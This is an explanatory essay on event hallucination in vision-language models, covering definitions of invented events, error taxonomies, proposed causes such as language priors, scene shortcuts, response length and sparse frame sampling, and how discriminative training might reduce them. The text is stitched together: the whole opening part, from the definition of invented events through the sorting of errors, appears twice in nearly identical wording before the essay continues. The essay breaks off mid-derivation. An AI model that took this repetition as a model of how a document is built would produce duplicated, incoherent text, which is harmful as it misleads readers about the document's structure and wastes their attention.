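# Event hallucination in vision-language models, and whether discriminative training reduces it

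## What counts as an invented event

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images or video as input, usually with a written question, and answer in text. An event hallucination, or invented event, is an event that the answer states but the image or video does not support. *Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model's description of some zebras: "a kangaroo is hopping near the zebras, seemingly foraging". The picture contains no kangaroo, but a reader who could not see it would have little reason to doubt the sentence, because it is fluent and describes roughly how kangaroos behave.

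Many of the training methods proposed against such errors show the model wrong events next to right ones and train it to tell them apart. A model might get better at rejecting false sentences it is shown and still write just as many of its own. To check whether it also writes fewer, researchers have to decide which events count as invented, and the kangaroo is an unusually easy case.

### From picture to sentence

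Most current vision-language models have three parts, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making them more efficient. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A connector (also called a projector or merger) converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL, a family of openly available models, the patch vectors enter the language model's context exactly as word vectors do. The language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it receives the picture as extra tokens.

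In the next generation, Qwen3-VL, a small two-layer network compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token, and the developers put a written timestamp before each group of video frames (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, images and video from the start, but it still has a vision encoder that feeds visual tokens into the stream of text.

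The model then generates its answer one token at a time. If V stands for the visual tokens, T for the tokens of the question and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer Y of length L is

$$p(Y \mid V, T) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the picture, the question and everything the model has written so far. The basic procedure has no step for comparing the finished sentence with the picture, and it uses the same calculation to produce tokens that describe something visible and tokens that describe something invented.

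Developers train such a model in stages. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text in pictures, and then trained all three parts together on about two trillion more. After this broad training usually comes some fine-tuning on chosen questions and answers. In plain fine-tuning the developers take a picture, a question and a correct answer Y*, and adjust the model so as to reduce the loss

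$$-\log p(Y^* \mid V, T)$$

which amounts to making the correct answer more probable. The model meets no wrong answers. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the correct description gains, all other texts together must lose, but the loss does not single out the description with the kangaroo as one to avoid.

Discriminative training uses wrong answers as well as right ones. The model may learn to pick the right event from a list, to match a picture with its true caption rather than a false one, or to make the more faithful of two descriptions more probable relative to the other. For the zebra picture, the wrong answer might be the true caption with a kangaroo added.

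### Events that the picture does not show

It would be convenient to define an invented event as any event in the answer that is not visible in the picture. That definition fails, because people often ask these models for exactly such events. They want to know what caused a scene, what will follow from it, or what someone in it is trying to do. This is event reasoning, and Tao, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MEEL*, a paper on training models for it, write it as

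$$E^t = M(E, I, R)$$

Here E is an event given as a sentence, I is an image, R is a relation such as cause, result or intention, M is the model, and Eᵗ is the target event that the model has to supply. In the worked example, E is "The buildings and facilities were damaged", R is "cause", and I is a picture of the scene. The correct answer is that a hurricane or other severe weather caused the damage. Nobody could infer this from the sentence alone, since fires, earthquakes and wars also damage buildings. The image supplies the circumstances that make a hurricane the reasonable answer.

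A photograph taken after a hurricane doesn't show the hurricane itself, so a checker that compared a model's answer with the photograph's visible contents would count "hurricane" as a hallucination even though it is correct. The same problem affects whole datasets. *VisualCOMET* (2020) pairs 59,000 still images with 1.4 million written inferences about what may have happened before, what may happen after and what the people intend. By design, nearly all of this is not visible in the images.

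With video, an inferred event can sometimes be checked against the original footage. In the task set by *Visual Abductive Reasoning* (2022), the model gets a video as a series of events with one held back, and has to describe what the missing event probably was. A single photograph has no missing footage to check against, so the test has to be whether the visible evidence supports the inference, which is a matter of degree.

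An invented event is one that the image contradicts or gives no evidence for. Suppose a photograph shows guests standing around chatting on the grass at an outdoor gathering, with smoke drifting across it. Their standing on the grass is a depicted event, because the participants and the action are both visible. If an answer says that someone is grilling food just out of view, that event is not depicted, but the evidence makes it likely, so it does not count as invented. If the answer says that a guest burned her hand on the grill, that event is invented because nothing in the photograph supports it, though it may be true. An answer that has the guests running from a fire also invents an event, because the photograph contradicts it.

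Hessel, Hwang and colleagues (2022) collected 363,000 inferences of this sort on 103,000 images for *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, the source of the smoke and grill example. Each worker wrote down a visible clue, drew a box around it and wrote an inference it prompted. For example, wet pavement suggested that it had rained recently, and large trash containers suggested that there was a business nearby. The workers also rated their confidence, calling 31 per cent of the inferences definitely right, 51 per cent likely and 18 per cent possible. Hessel and colleagues point out that even the "definite" inferences are almost never certain, since pavements get wet in other ways.

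The boxes matter more here than the ratings. Hessel and colleagues gave a human rater an image's inferences and the regions that had prompted them, in no particular order, and the rater matched them correctly 92.3 per cent of the time on average over 101 images. A reader can usually trace a good inference back to the part of the picture it came from, but the burned hand can't be traced to anything in the picture.

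Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) give the most usable version of this line in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, as instructions for paid annotators. An answer hallucinates where it is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be" given the image. Calling a street Parisian is fine if the Eiffel Tower stands behind it, but placing a generic tropical beach in Thailand is a hallucination. Annotators should not accept "teacher" as a description of a man unless the picture makes that very clear, for instance by showing him in front of a class. Omissions don't count as hallucinations, because the annotators judge whether what the answer contains is true of the picture, not whether it is complete. They leave hedges such as "it looks like" or "possibly" unmarked, since expressing doubt is desirable, but they still judge the hedged claim, so they check "possibly a kangaroo" against the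 image just as they would "a kangaroo".

One of their examples is a borderline event. An answer explains that a man looks sad because he lost his job. Annotators are to accept this if his face and posture show sadness and the picture also has clear signs of a dismissal, such as a termination notice or a box that he is filling with his office belongings. If the box is the only such sign, he might have been dismissed, but he might also have resigned or be moving to another floor. Reasonable people will disagree about whether "he lost his job" is then an inference or an invention, and the wording of the question will influence them. The claim seems acceptable as a reply to "why might he be sad?" but goes too far in a plain description of the photograph.

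Annotators do disagree in practice. Mickus and colleagues had three annotators mark each answer, then measured their agreement on whether it contained any hallucination, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was 0.41 for randomly chosen model outputs and still only 0.57 for answers that people had written with a deliberate mistake. In one item the model, asked in French what the black sheep is doing, replied that it was grazing with its head down. All three annotators called this an invention, but one marked the entire answer and another marked four separate phrases. The automatic judge had classed the answer as a misdescription of something present. Any count of invented events depends on such judgments, so a small difference between two models may reflect only what the annotators happened to count as invented.

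Human captions do not give a clean standard either. The creators of Flickr30K, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, assumed that its captions contain only what one can get from the image alone. van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, found many captions that go further. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports the same habit in Dutch and German. Caption writers often took a woman with an infant to be the mother, and for one photograph, writers in English, Dutch and German suggested that the woman was the grandmother. A model's caption that repeats this guess would match the human captions, and the guess may well be true, but the photograph does not establish it.

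### Sorting the errors

Researchers also differ over which errors count as event hallucinations. Jiang and colleagues sort hallucinations into four types. In an object hallucination, the model describes something that is not in the image or gives an object the wrong name. In an attribute hallucination, it gets a real object's colour, size, shape or position wrong. In a relation hallucination, it misstates the relation between two objects that are both present, for example by placing one on top of the other when they are side by side. In an event hallucination, it must both describe a target that does not exist and build a complete event around it, with attributes, relations and actions. "A kangaroo" alone would be an object hallucination, but a kangaroo that hops and forages near the zebras is an event hallucination. Another of their examples is a squirrel that a model invented as the target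 of a chase.

Jiang and colleagues count something as an event hallucination only if it involves a non-existent target, which makes the type narrower than one might expect. Their example of a relation hallucination is a description of a person riding a bicycle when the picture shows the person standing next to it. Because the person and the bicycle are both real, their scheme does not count the false ride as an event hallucination. Yet riding is an event, with a participant and an action, and it did not happen in this picture. The broad sense of event hallucination covers any stated event that the picture does not support, so it includes the ride. I think the broad sense matters even more for event reasoning, where false causes and intentions are mostly attributed to people who are really there.

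## What counts as an invented event

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images or video as input, usually with a written question, and answer in text. An event hallucination, or invented event, is an event that a model describes in its answer but that the image or video does not support. *Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model's description of some zebras: "a kangaroo is hopping near the zebras, seemingly foraging". The picture has no kangaroo. The sentence is fluent and the behaviour is fairly typical of a kangaroo, so a reader who could not see the picture would have little reason to doubt it.

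Many of the training methods proposed to reduce such errors show the model wrong events next to right ones and train it to tell them apart. A model trained this way might get better at rejecting false sentences it is given and still write just as many of its own. To check whether this has happened, researchers must decide which events count as invented, and the kangaroo is an unusually easy case.

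### From picture to sentence

Most current vision-language models have three parts, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making them more efficient. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A connector (also called a projector or merger) converts those vectors into the format that the third part, a language model, uses for text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, a family of openly available models, the patch vectors enter the language model's context just as the vectors for words do. The language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it receives the picture as extra tokens.

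According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network to compress each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. For video, the developers put a written timestamp before each group of frames. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 was trained natively on mixed text, images and video, but it still has a vision encoder that feeds visual tokens into the stream of text.

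The model then generates its answer one token at a time. If V stands for the visual tokens, T for the tokens of the question and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer Y of length L is

$$p(Y \mid V, T) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the picture, the question and everything the model has written so far. The basic procedure has no separate step in which the model compares the finished sentence with the image. The same calculation produces both tokens that describe something visible and tokens that add something that isn't in the picture.

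Developers train such a model in stages. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text in pictures, and then trained all three parts together on about two trillion more. After this broad training comes fine-tuning on chosen questions and answers. In plain fine-tuning the developers take a picture, a question and a correct answer Y*, and adjust the model so as to reduce the loss

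$$-\log p(Y^* \mid V, T)$$

which amounts to making the correct answer more probable. The model meets no wrong answers. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the correct description gains, all other texts together must lose, but the loss does not single out the description with the kangaroo as one to avoid.

Discriminative training uses wrong answers as well as right ones. The model may have to pick the right event from a list, match a picture with its true caption rather than a false one, or raise the probability of the more faithful of two descriptions relative to the other. For the zebra picture, the wrong answer might be the true caption with a kangaroo added.

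### Events that the picture does not show

It would be convenient to define an invented event as any event in the answer that is not visible in the picture. That definition fails, because people often ask these models for exactly such events. They want to know what caused a scene, what will follow from it, or what someone in it is trying to do. This is event reasoning, and Tao, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MEEL*, a paper on training models for it, write it as

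$$E^t = M(E, I, R)$$

Here E is an event written as a sentence, I is an image, R is a relation such as cause, result or intention, M is the model, and Eᵗ is the target event the model must supply. In the worked example, E is "The buildings and facilities were damaged", R is "cause", and I is a picture of the scene. The correct answer is that a hurricane or other severe weather did the damage. Nobody could infer this from the sentence alone, because fires, earthquakes and wars also damage buildings. The image shows the circumstances that make a hurricane the reasonable answer.

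A photograph taken after a hurricane doesn't show the hurricane. A checker that compared answers only with the visible contents of the photograph would count "hurricane" as a hallucination even when it was the correct answer. The same problem affects whole datasets. *VisualCOMET* (2020) pairs 59,000 still images with 1.4 million written inferences about what may have happened before, what may happen after and what the people intend, and much of this is deliberately not visible in the images.

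With video, an inferred event can sometimes be checked against footage the model wasn't shown. In the task from *Visual Abductive Reasoning* (2022), the model gets a video as a series of events with one event removed, and has to write down what the missing event probably was. A single photograph has no missing footage to check against, so the test has to be whether the visible evidence supports the inference, which is a matter of degree.

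An event in a model's answer is invented if the image contradicts it or provides no evidence for it. Suppose a photograph shows guests standing on the grass and chatting at an outdoor gathering, with smoke drifting across the scene. The guests standing on the grass is a depicted event, because the participants and the action are both visible. The photograph doesn't show anyone grilling food, but the evidence makes it likely that someone is doing so just out of view, so an answer that mentions grilling hasn't invented it. If the answer adds that a guest burned her hand on the grill, that event is unsupported and therefore invented. It may be true, but nothing in the photograph bears on it. An answer that describes the guests running from a fire also invents an event, since the photograph shows them standing around chatting.

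The smoke and grill example comes from *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (Hessel, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), which presents 363,000 inferences of this sort about 103,000 images. Workers wrote down a visible clue, drew a box around it and wrote an inference from it. For example, they inferred from wet pavement that it had rained recently, and from large trash containers that there was a business nearby. They rated 31 per cent of their own inferences as definitely right, 51 per cent as likely and 18 per cent as possible. Hessel and colleagues point out that even the "definite" inferences are rarely certain, since pavements get wet in other ways.

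The boxes matter more here than the ratings. Hessel and colleagues gave a human rater the inferences written about an image and, separately, the regions that had prompted them. Over 101 images, the rater matched them correctly 92.3 per cent of the time on average. A reader can usually trace a good inference back to the part of the picture it came from, but the burned hand can't be traced to any part.

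Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, turned this distinction into usable instructions for paid annotators. Part of an answer is a hallucination if it is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be" given the image. Calling a street Parisian is fine if the Eiffel Tower stands behind it, but saying that a generic tropical beach is in Thailand is a hallucination. Annotators mark the word "teacher" unless the picture makes the man's job very clear, for instance by showing him in front of a class. Omissions don't count, because annotators judge whether the answer is true of the picture, not whether it is complete. They leave hedges such as "it looks like" or "possibly" unmarked, since expressing doubt is desirable, but they still judge the hedged claim, so a kangaroo that is "possibly" near the zebras still counts as a hallucination.

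One of their examples is an event, and it is a borderline case. An answer says that a man looks sad because he lost his job. Annotators are to accept this if his face and posture show sadness and the picture also has clear signs of a dismissal, such as a termination notice and a box that he is filling with his office belongings. If the picture showed the box but no notice, he might have lost his job, but he might also have resigned or be moving to another floor. Reasonable people will disagree about whether "he lost his job" is then an inference or an invention, and it will depend partly on what someone asked. It seems acceptable as a reply to "why might he be sad?" but goes too far in a plain description of the photograph.

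Annotators disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Mickus and colleagues had three annotators mark each answer and measured their agreement on whether it contained any hallucination, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.41 for randomly chosen model outputs and still only 0.57 for answers that people had written with a deliberate mistake. One question, in French, was what the black sheep is doing, and the model replied that it was grazing with its head down. All three annotators called this an invention, but one marked the entire answer and another marked four separate phrases. The automatic judge had classed it as a misdescription of something really present. Any count of invented events is therefore imprecise, and a small difference between two models may reflect only how the annotators judged the answers.

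Human captions do not give a clean standard either. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) found that the captions in Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with crowdsourced descriptions, often include information that one cannot get from the image alone, contrary to what researchers had assumed. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports the same habit in Dutch and German. Writers often assumed that a woman with an infant was the mother, and for one photograph, writers in English, Dutch and German suggested that the woman was the grandmother. That guess may well be right, but a model that repeats it asserts something the photograph does not establish, even though it agrees with the human captions.

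### Sorting the errors

Researchers also differ over which errors count as event hallucinations. Jiang and colleagues sort hallucinations into four types. In an object hallucination, the model describes an object that is not in the image or gives an object the wrong name. In an attribute hallucination, the object is real but the model gets its colour, size, shape or position wrong. In a relation hallucination, the model misstates how two objects in the image are related, for example by putting one on top of the other when they are side by side. In an event hallucination, the model describes a target that does not exist and builds a complete event around it, with attributes, relations and actions. Mentioning a nonexistent kangaroo would be only an object hallucination, but describing it hopping and foraging near zebras is an event hallucination. Another of their examples is a squirrel that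 interrupts playtime and sets off a chase.

Jiang and colleagues' category of event hallucination is narrow because it requires a non-existent target. Their example of a relation hallucination is a person described as riding a bicycle while standing next to it. The person and the bicycle are both real, so their scheme does not count the error as an event hallucination, even though the ride did not happen. A broader definition, covering any stated event that the picture does not support, would include it. The broader definition suits event reasoning better, because a description can easily give a false cause or intention for people who really are in the picture. Event hallucination figures that follow Jiang and colleagues' scheme leave out such errors.

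For video, the survey *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies errors by whether the footage contains visual evidence for the claim. If it does, but the model gets the order, duration, number or participants wrong, the error is called dynamic distortion. Examples include reversing two actions, miscounting repeated ones, and merging two people from different scenes into one. If there is no clear visual evidence, the error is called content fabrication. The model may report cooking because the scene is a kitchen, or a bursting watermelon because someone shot at it, although the watermelon stayed whole. Sound can also lead to fabrication, as when a model describes lightning because there is thunder on the soundtrack. The bicycle ride would probably count as fabrication under this scheme, since the footage shows a bicycle but no sign of riding.

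Huang and colleagues give the output "The person is STANDING UP" as a boundary case. If the video shows the person sitting down, the error is a distortion, because the model has reversed a real movement. If the video shows no movement between sitting and standing, the error is a fabrication. The output is the same in both cases, so nobody can classify the error from the text alone. Their general definition, which requires a hallucination to contradict the observable evidence, does not quite match their checklist. A fabricated event that supposedly took place off camera contradicts none of that evidence, but the checklist would still catch it.

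It can be impossible to tell from a still photograph whether someone halfway out of a chair is standing up or sitting down. In video, the broad sense of event hallucination covers all fabrications and most distortions. For example, if a person jumps twice and the description mentions three jumps, the third is invented. Errors that involve only the order of events fit less well. If a description says someone cracked the eggs after heating the pan, but the video shows the reverse, both events happened and only their order is wrong.

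## Why models describe events that did not happen

A model that says a woman is riding a bicycle when she is carrying it has identified the woman and the bicycle correctly but the action incorrectly. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such errors, some based on the text the model has learned to predict and others on the information it extracts from the image. Some of the evidence for these explanations comes from experiments in which researchers changed one factor and saw the errors change, while the rest shows only correlations.

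### The language prior

A language model gives some sentences a higher probability than others even when it has no picture to go on. People ride bicycles far more often than they carry them, and writing about bicycles reflects this. The probability that a model gives to a text before it takes the picture into account is its language prior. With V for the picture, T for the question and Y for a possible answer, Bayes' rule separates the prior from what the picture contributes:

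$$\log p(Y \mid V, T) = \log p(Y \mid T) + \log \frac{p(V \mid T, Y)}{p(V \mid T)}$$

The first term on the right is the prior. The second is positive if the picture is more likely when Y is true than in general, and negative if it is less likely.

Suppose that a model's prior is 0.9 for "riding" and 0.1 for "carrying", and that the picture favours carrying by 5 to 1. These numbers are only illustrative. In a comparison of two answers p(V | T) cancels, so the odds of riding against carrying are

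$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{9}{5}$$

The picture therefore lowers the probability of "riding" from 90 per cent to 9/14, or 64 per cent. A model that always writes the most probable word will still write "riding" every time. "Carrying" would become more probable only if the picture favoured it by more than 9 to 1. At 100 to 1, the probability of "riding" would fall to about 8 per cent.

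A probability of 64 per cent for riding is not necessarily a mistake. If nine in ten such pictures showed someone riding, and this one were ambiguous, riding would be the best guess. But a clear photograph of a woman with a bicycle on her shoulder ought to favour carrying by thousands to one. If a model gets only 5 to 1 from it, the weak evidence contributes to the error as much as the strong prior does. Either problem can produce the same false sentence, so nobody can tell from the output alone which term caused it. The equation is a way of accounting for a model's probabilities, and a real model does not compute the two terms separately.

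### Scenes and objects that suggest an action

*EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a video test built around two suspected sources of error. The first is the language prior, which leads a model to say that someone is drinking coffee because texts so often mention people drinking coffee. The second is a learned association between pictures and words. Two of the tested models said that a girl was riding a bicycle, apparently because both were in view. This second error belongs to the evidence term in the equation, because captions pair people and bicycles with riding so often that the model treats the objects themselves as evidence of a ride.

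The test has 400 mostly short videos and 711 questions, in two groups. The videos in the first group show everyday events, and each question pairs the right subject with a different common action that did not take place. The videos in the second group show events that three annotators all judged uncommon, either throughout the video or mixed with ordinary events. The questions for this group ask whether a more common event occurred or, for the mixed videos, whether anything unexpected happened. The models also had to describe the videos in the second group in detail, and GPT-4o compared each description with the true event.

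On the everyday videos, GPT-4o answered every yes/no question correctly. VILA, the best of the eight open models, got 83 per cent right, Video-LLaVA 41 per cent and ShareGPT4Video 7 per cent. On videos that were unusual throughout, the same four models scored 83, 54, 31 and 11 per cent respectively. People answered almost everything correctly. When Zhang and colleagues asked about the objects in the videos instead, the two models they tested did about as well as people, so the difficulty is with the events.

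It is less clear that the prior explains the lowest scores. The questions about everyday videos are about things that did not happen, so the right answer is no, and a model that tends to say yes will get them wrong however common the event is. ShareGPT4Video scored 7 per cent on these questions, where guessing would give about 50 per cent, but 68 per cent on the mixed videos, where yes is sometimes the right answer. A tendency to say yes explains these scores at least as well as a strong prior does.

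Asking a model to describe a video doesn't suggest an answer, as a yes/no question can. GPT-4o's descriptions matched the true event in 48 per cent of the unusual videos and VILA's in 19 per cent. However, a description that leaves out the unusual event also fails, so these figures don't measure how often the models invented events. The models all date from 2023 and 2024, and the best of them were already close to solving the yes/no half of the test.

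Zhang and colleagues' evidence for the language prior is correlational, because they compared different videos and did not vary how expected an event was while keeping the video fixed. Their closest approach to an intervention was a contrastive decoding method, which subtracts part of the model's prediction for a version of the video with fewer frames. The method raised yes/no accuracy by two to three percentage points in three models, but it acts on object cues as well as on the prior.

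In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) suspected that models favor a coherent story over what is actually visible, a tendency they called a narrative prior. In one of their examples, a model given a resort commercial invented an event to link two separate scenes. To test the idea, they made 9,000 composite videos by inserting clips from other videos at the start, middle or end of 1,000 videos. The inserted clips varied in how similar they were to the rest of the video. A model that has this prior should invent links to the inserted clip or ignore it.

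In the most direct comparison, three models received eight frames from the original video, then the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. The average share of invented events in a description rose from 48.3 to 52.3 per cent for Video-LLaVA, from 46.3 to 47.9 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 24.9 to 26.6 for LLaVA-OneVision. The inserted frame therefore added about two to four points to rates that were already high without it. Even this small rise may have a simpler explanation, because a single frame from an unrelated clip is hard to interpret, and a wrong description of it counts as an invented event whether or not it links the clip to the rest of the video.

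The models also left out the inserted event more often when it was in a composite. Video-LLaVA, for instance, omitted it 91 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent when it saw the clip alone. But the model had eight frames of the clip in the second case and only one in the composite, which could easily account for the difference. Lee and colleagues show by intervention that an out-of-place clip causes additional errors, but not that a preference for coherent stories is the reason.

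A third line of work concerns training. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (Zhu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) reports that after plain fine-tuning on detailed action captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote longer and more specific descriptions, but some included actions that suited the setting and did not take place. For example, it described someone in a kitchen video opening a drawer and taking out a bowl. In a video of a shot-putter, a horizontal bar in the background apparently led it to describe a long jump.

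One explanation is that a scene stays in view for the whole clip, while the movement that matters may last only a moment. For example, plain fine-tuning lowers the loss whether the model recognises pouring from the movement of the hands or guesses it from the bottles on the counter. The guess is easier to learn, and detailed captions then train the model to elaborate on it.

The examples are convincing evidence that richer captions can lead a model to describe events that suit the scene but did not happen, though on average the captions did not make this model worse. Human annotators checked descriptions of 400 videos without knowing which model had written each one. They found an unsupported action in 29.8 per cent of the original model's descriptions and 28.8 per cent of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model also mentioned more of the actions that did occur, 70.2 per cent compared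 with 66.4 per cent.

The evidence for the shortcut itself is better. Zhu and colleagues spliced the action clips among unrelated footage before fine-tuning, so that the surroundings no longer helped to predict the caption. The rate of unsupported actions fell from 28.8 to 25.2 per cent, a reduction of 3.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.3). Because this was an intervention, it suggests that reliance on surroundings causes some of the invented actions, though not most.

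### Longer descriptions

Jiang and colleagues had six models describe the same images briefly and at length, then used a detector they had trained to sort the hallucinations by type. As InstructBLIP's descriptions of images from the COCO collection grew from an average of 10 tokens to 81, the share containing any hallucination rose from 10.9 to 64.5 per cent. Among those, the share with an event hallucination rose from 8.3 to 51.3 per cent. Multiplying the two shares gives an event hallucination in about 0.9 per cent of all short descriptions and 33 per cent of all long ones, a much steeper rise than in either published percentage.

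Some increase is inevitable, because a longer text has more room for errors. If a short description of length l contains an invented event with probability q, and the risk per token stays the same, a description of length L should contain at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^{L/l}$$

The table applies this to all six models. Its percentages follow from the figures that Jiang and colleagues give for COCO images.

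| Model | Average length, short and long (tokens) | Short descriptions with an invented event | Long descriptions with an invented event | Expected at a constant risk per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 10.3 and 80.6 | 0.9% | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-4V | 21.5 and 80.2 | 1.0% | 7% | 4% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 28.3 and 78.3 | 7% | 23% | 19% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.7 and 79.6 | 3% | 9% | 9% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 10.3 and 84.5 | 3% | 23% | 23% |
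| LLaVA | 37.3 and 88.3 | 20% | 32% | 40% |

InstructBLIP's long descriptions contain invented events almost five times as often as expected from their extra length alone. For MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5, the extra length explains almost the whole increase, and for the original LLaVA, invented events appear less often than expected. The calculation is rough because it treats stretches of text as independent. The counts also cover only events with a non-existent participant, and ten tokens leave little room for those. The detector's results correlated only moderately with human annotators' judgments (0.47, where 1 would be perfect).

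Where the risk grows as the text gets longer, the division into prior and evidence suggests a reason. The division applies to each token, and the prior for each token includes everything the model has already written. Once a description mentions a kangaroo near the zebras, "hopping" and "foraging" are likely words whatever the picture shows.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that length is not the real cause of these hallucinations. They ran LLaVA 1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 COCO images and recorded how far into each response hallucinated objects appeared. These objects normally cluster towards the end, and the usual explanation is that uncertainty builds up as the model writes. The researchers then changed the context. In one experiment they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of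 the original area. In the other they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes made hallucinated objects appear earlier, and adding more descriptive sentences moved them earlier still.

Zheng and colleagues think that a response has to meet two conflicting demands. It should be complete, so the model keeps adding content, and coherent, so the model avoids repeating itself. Once the model has mentioned everything it recognises in the picture, it continues with things that would fit. On this account, the model reaches that point sooner when the picture is cropped, because there is less to mention, or when the prompt already describes some of what is there. A simple build-up of errors would not predict these effects.

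Two further results from the same researchers fit this account. When the models received five different prompts for each image, only about 30 per cent of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in just one of the five responses. The models therefore invent much the same objects whenever they are given the same image, rather than making random errors. A form of contrastive decoding that made suspected objects less probable also cut the share of LLaVA 1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 52.2 to 41.6 per cent, with almost no change in caption length.

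The cropping and the added sentences are interventions, so the effect of context is well supported for objects in these older models. They show that hallucinations come sooner, but not necessarily that there are more of them. The researchers did not count events. It seems plausible that a model with no objects left to name will start describing what the animals are doing or what the people intend, but that is an extrapolation.

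### Motion, order and attention

The evidence term can also be weak because the model never receives the relevant information. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, many video models process frames with encoders designed for still images and then pool the results, which tends to discard the cues that distinguish one movement from another. Sampling only some of the frames loses more information. The composite videos that Lee and colleagues made last 199 seconds on average, so a model that takes eight frames from one sees a frame about every 25 seconds. Someone could sit down, stand up and leave the room between two frames. If the frames fit two actions equally well, the evidence ratio is 1 to 1 and the result depends only on the prior. In the bicycle example, the probability of riding would return to 90 per cent.

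Giving models more frames helps. When Lee and colleagues increased the number from 8 to 64, the share of invented events in mPLUG-Owl3's descriptions fell from 36.7 to 21.5 per cent. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's share fell from 43.1 to 34.4 per cent at 32 frames, then rose to 36.7 at 64. In the human evaluation by Zhu and colleagues, going from one frame per second to four reduced the share of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions that contained unsupported actions only from 32.0 to 28.7 per cent. These interventions show that missing frames are one cause of invented events, but models still invent many events when given more frames. The experiments did not alter the encoder or the pooling, so the survey's explanation remains largely untested.

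The evidence on the order of events is correlational. Lee and colleagues asked paired yes/no questions about the inserted clips and gave credit only if a model answered both correctly, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97 per cent on whether an event was present and 60 per cent on whether it came before or after its neighbour. GPT-4o scored 70 per cent on presence and 15 per cent on order. Its order score is below chance, which suggests that it often gave the same answer to both questions. Recognising an event and placing it in sequence are evidently separate abilities, though order questions may also be harder to parse.

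Even when the information is present, a model may make little use of it. Attention weights determine how much each token draws directly on the tokens before it. In *Video-CoE*, Su, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined these weights as open models processed a video and chose what would happen next from a list. The answer-option tokens attended far less to visual tokens than to text. The models' written reasoning showed a similar pattern. They summarised the video coarsely, discussed each option, and then chose whichever seemed most closely related. The best model tested, Qwen3-VL, averaged 66.9 per cent.

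The supplement to *Video-CoE* explains that the weights are averages over all layers and attention heads. Su and colleagues measured them at the options rather than in the generated answer, because later tokens already contain information from earlier ones. But this also makes a low weight hard to interpret, because information from the video can reach an option through the words of the question, without the option attending to the video directly.

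If low visual attention caused the bad predictions, raising it should improve them. Su and colleagues tried existing methods that amplify attention to visual tokens while the model is answering, and prompts that urge it to rely on the video. Neither helped, and performance even fell. Plain fine-tuning and a standard form of reinforcement learning both improved prediction without raising visual attention much. Their own training method improved prediction and raised visual attention, but it also taught the models to reason differently, so its results cannot isolate the effect of attention.

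Zheng and colleagues found something similar for objects. They tested whether the share of attention on the image could distinguish hallucinated objects from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.45 for LLaVA 1.5, 0.57 for Qwen-VL-Chat and 0.64 for MiniGPT-4. Comparing where on the image the attention fell worked better, scoring 0.76 to 0.82. So far, low total attention to the image correlates with poor event prediction, but it is not a very reliable sign of hallucination.

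### What training with wrong answers could change

Discriminative training widens the gap between the probability of a right answer and that of a wrong one. For a picture of a woman carrying a bicycle, the gap is

$$\log \frac{p(\text{carrying} \mid V, T)}{p(\text{riding} \mid V, T)} = \log \frac{p(\text{carrying} \mid T)}{p(\text{riding} \mid T)} + \log \frac{p(V \mid T, \text{carrying})}{p(V \mid T, \text{riding})}$$

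The training can widen it through either term. If "riding" is always the wrong answer in the training data, the model can make "riding" less probable for every picture. It will then describe fewer rides that did not happen, but it will also miss real ones.

Suppose the data also include a picture of the woman riding, with the right and wrong answers exchanged. Call the two pictures V_c and V_r. When the two gaps are added together, the priors cancel and only the evidence is left:

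$$\log \frac{p(V_c \mid T, \text{carrying})}{p(V_c \mid T, \text{riding})} + \log \frac{p(V_r \mid T, \text{riding})}{p(V_r \mid T, \text{carrying})}$$

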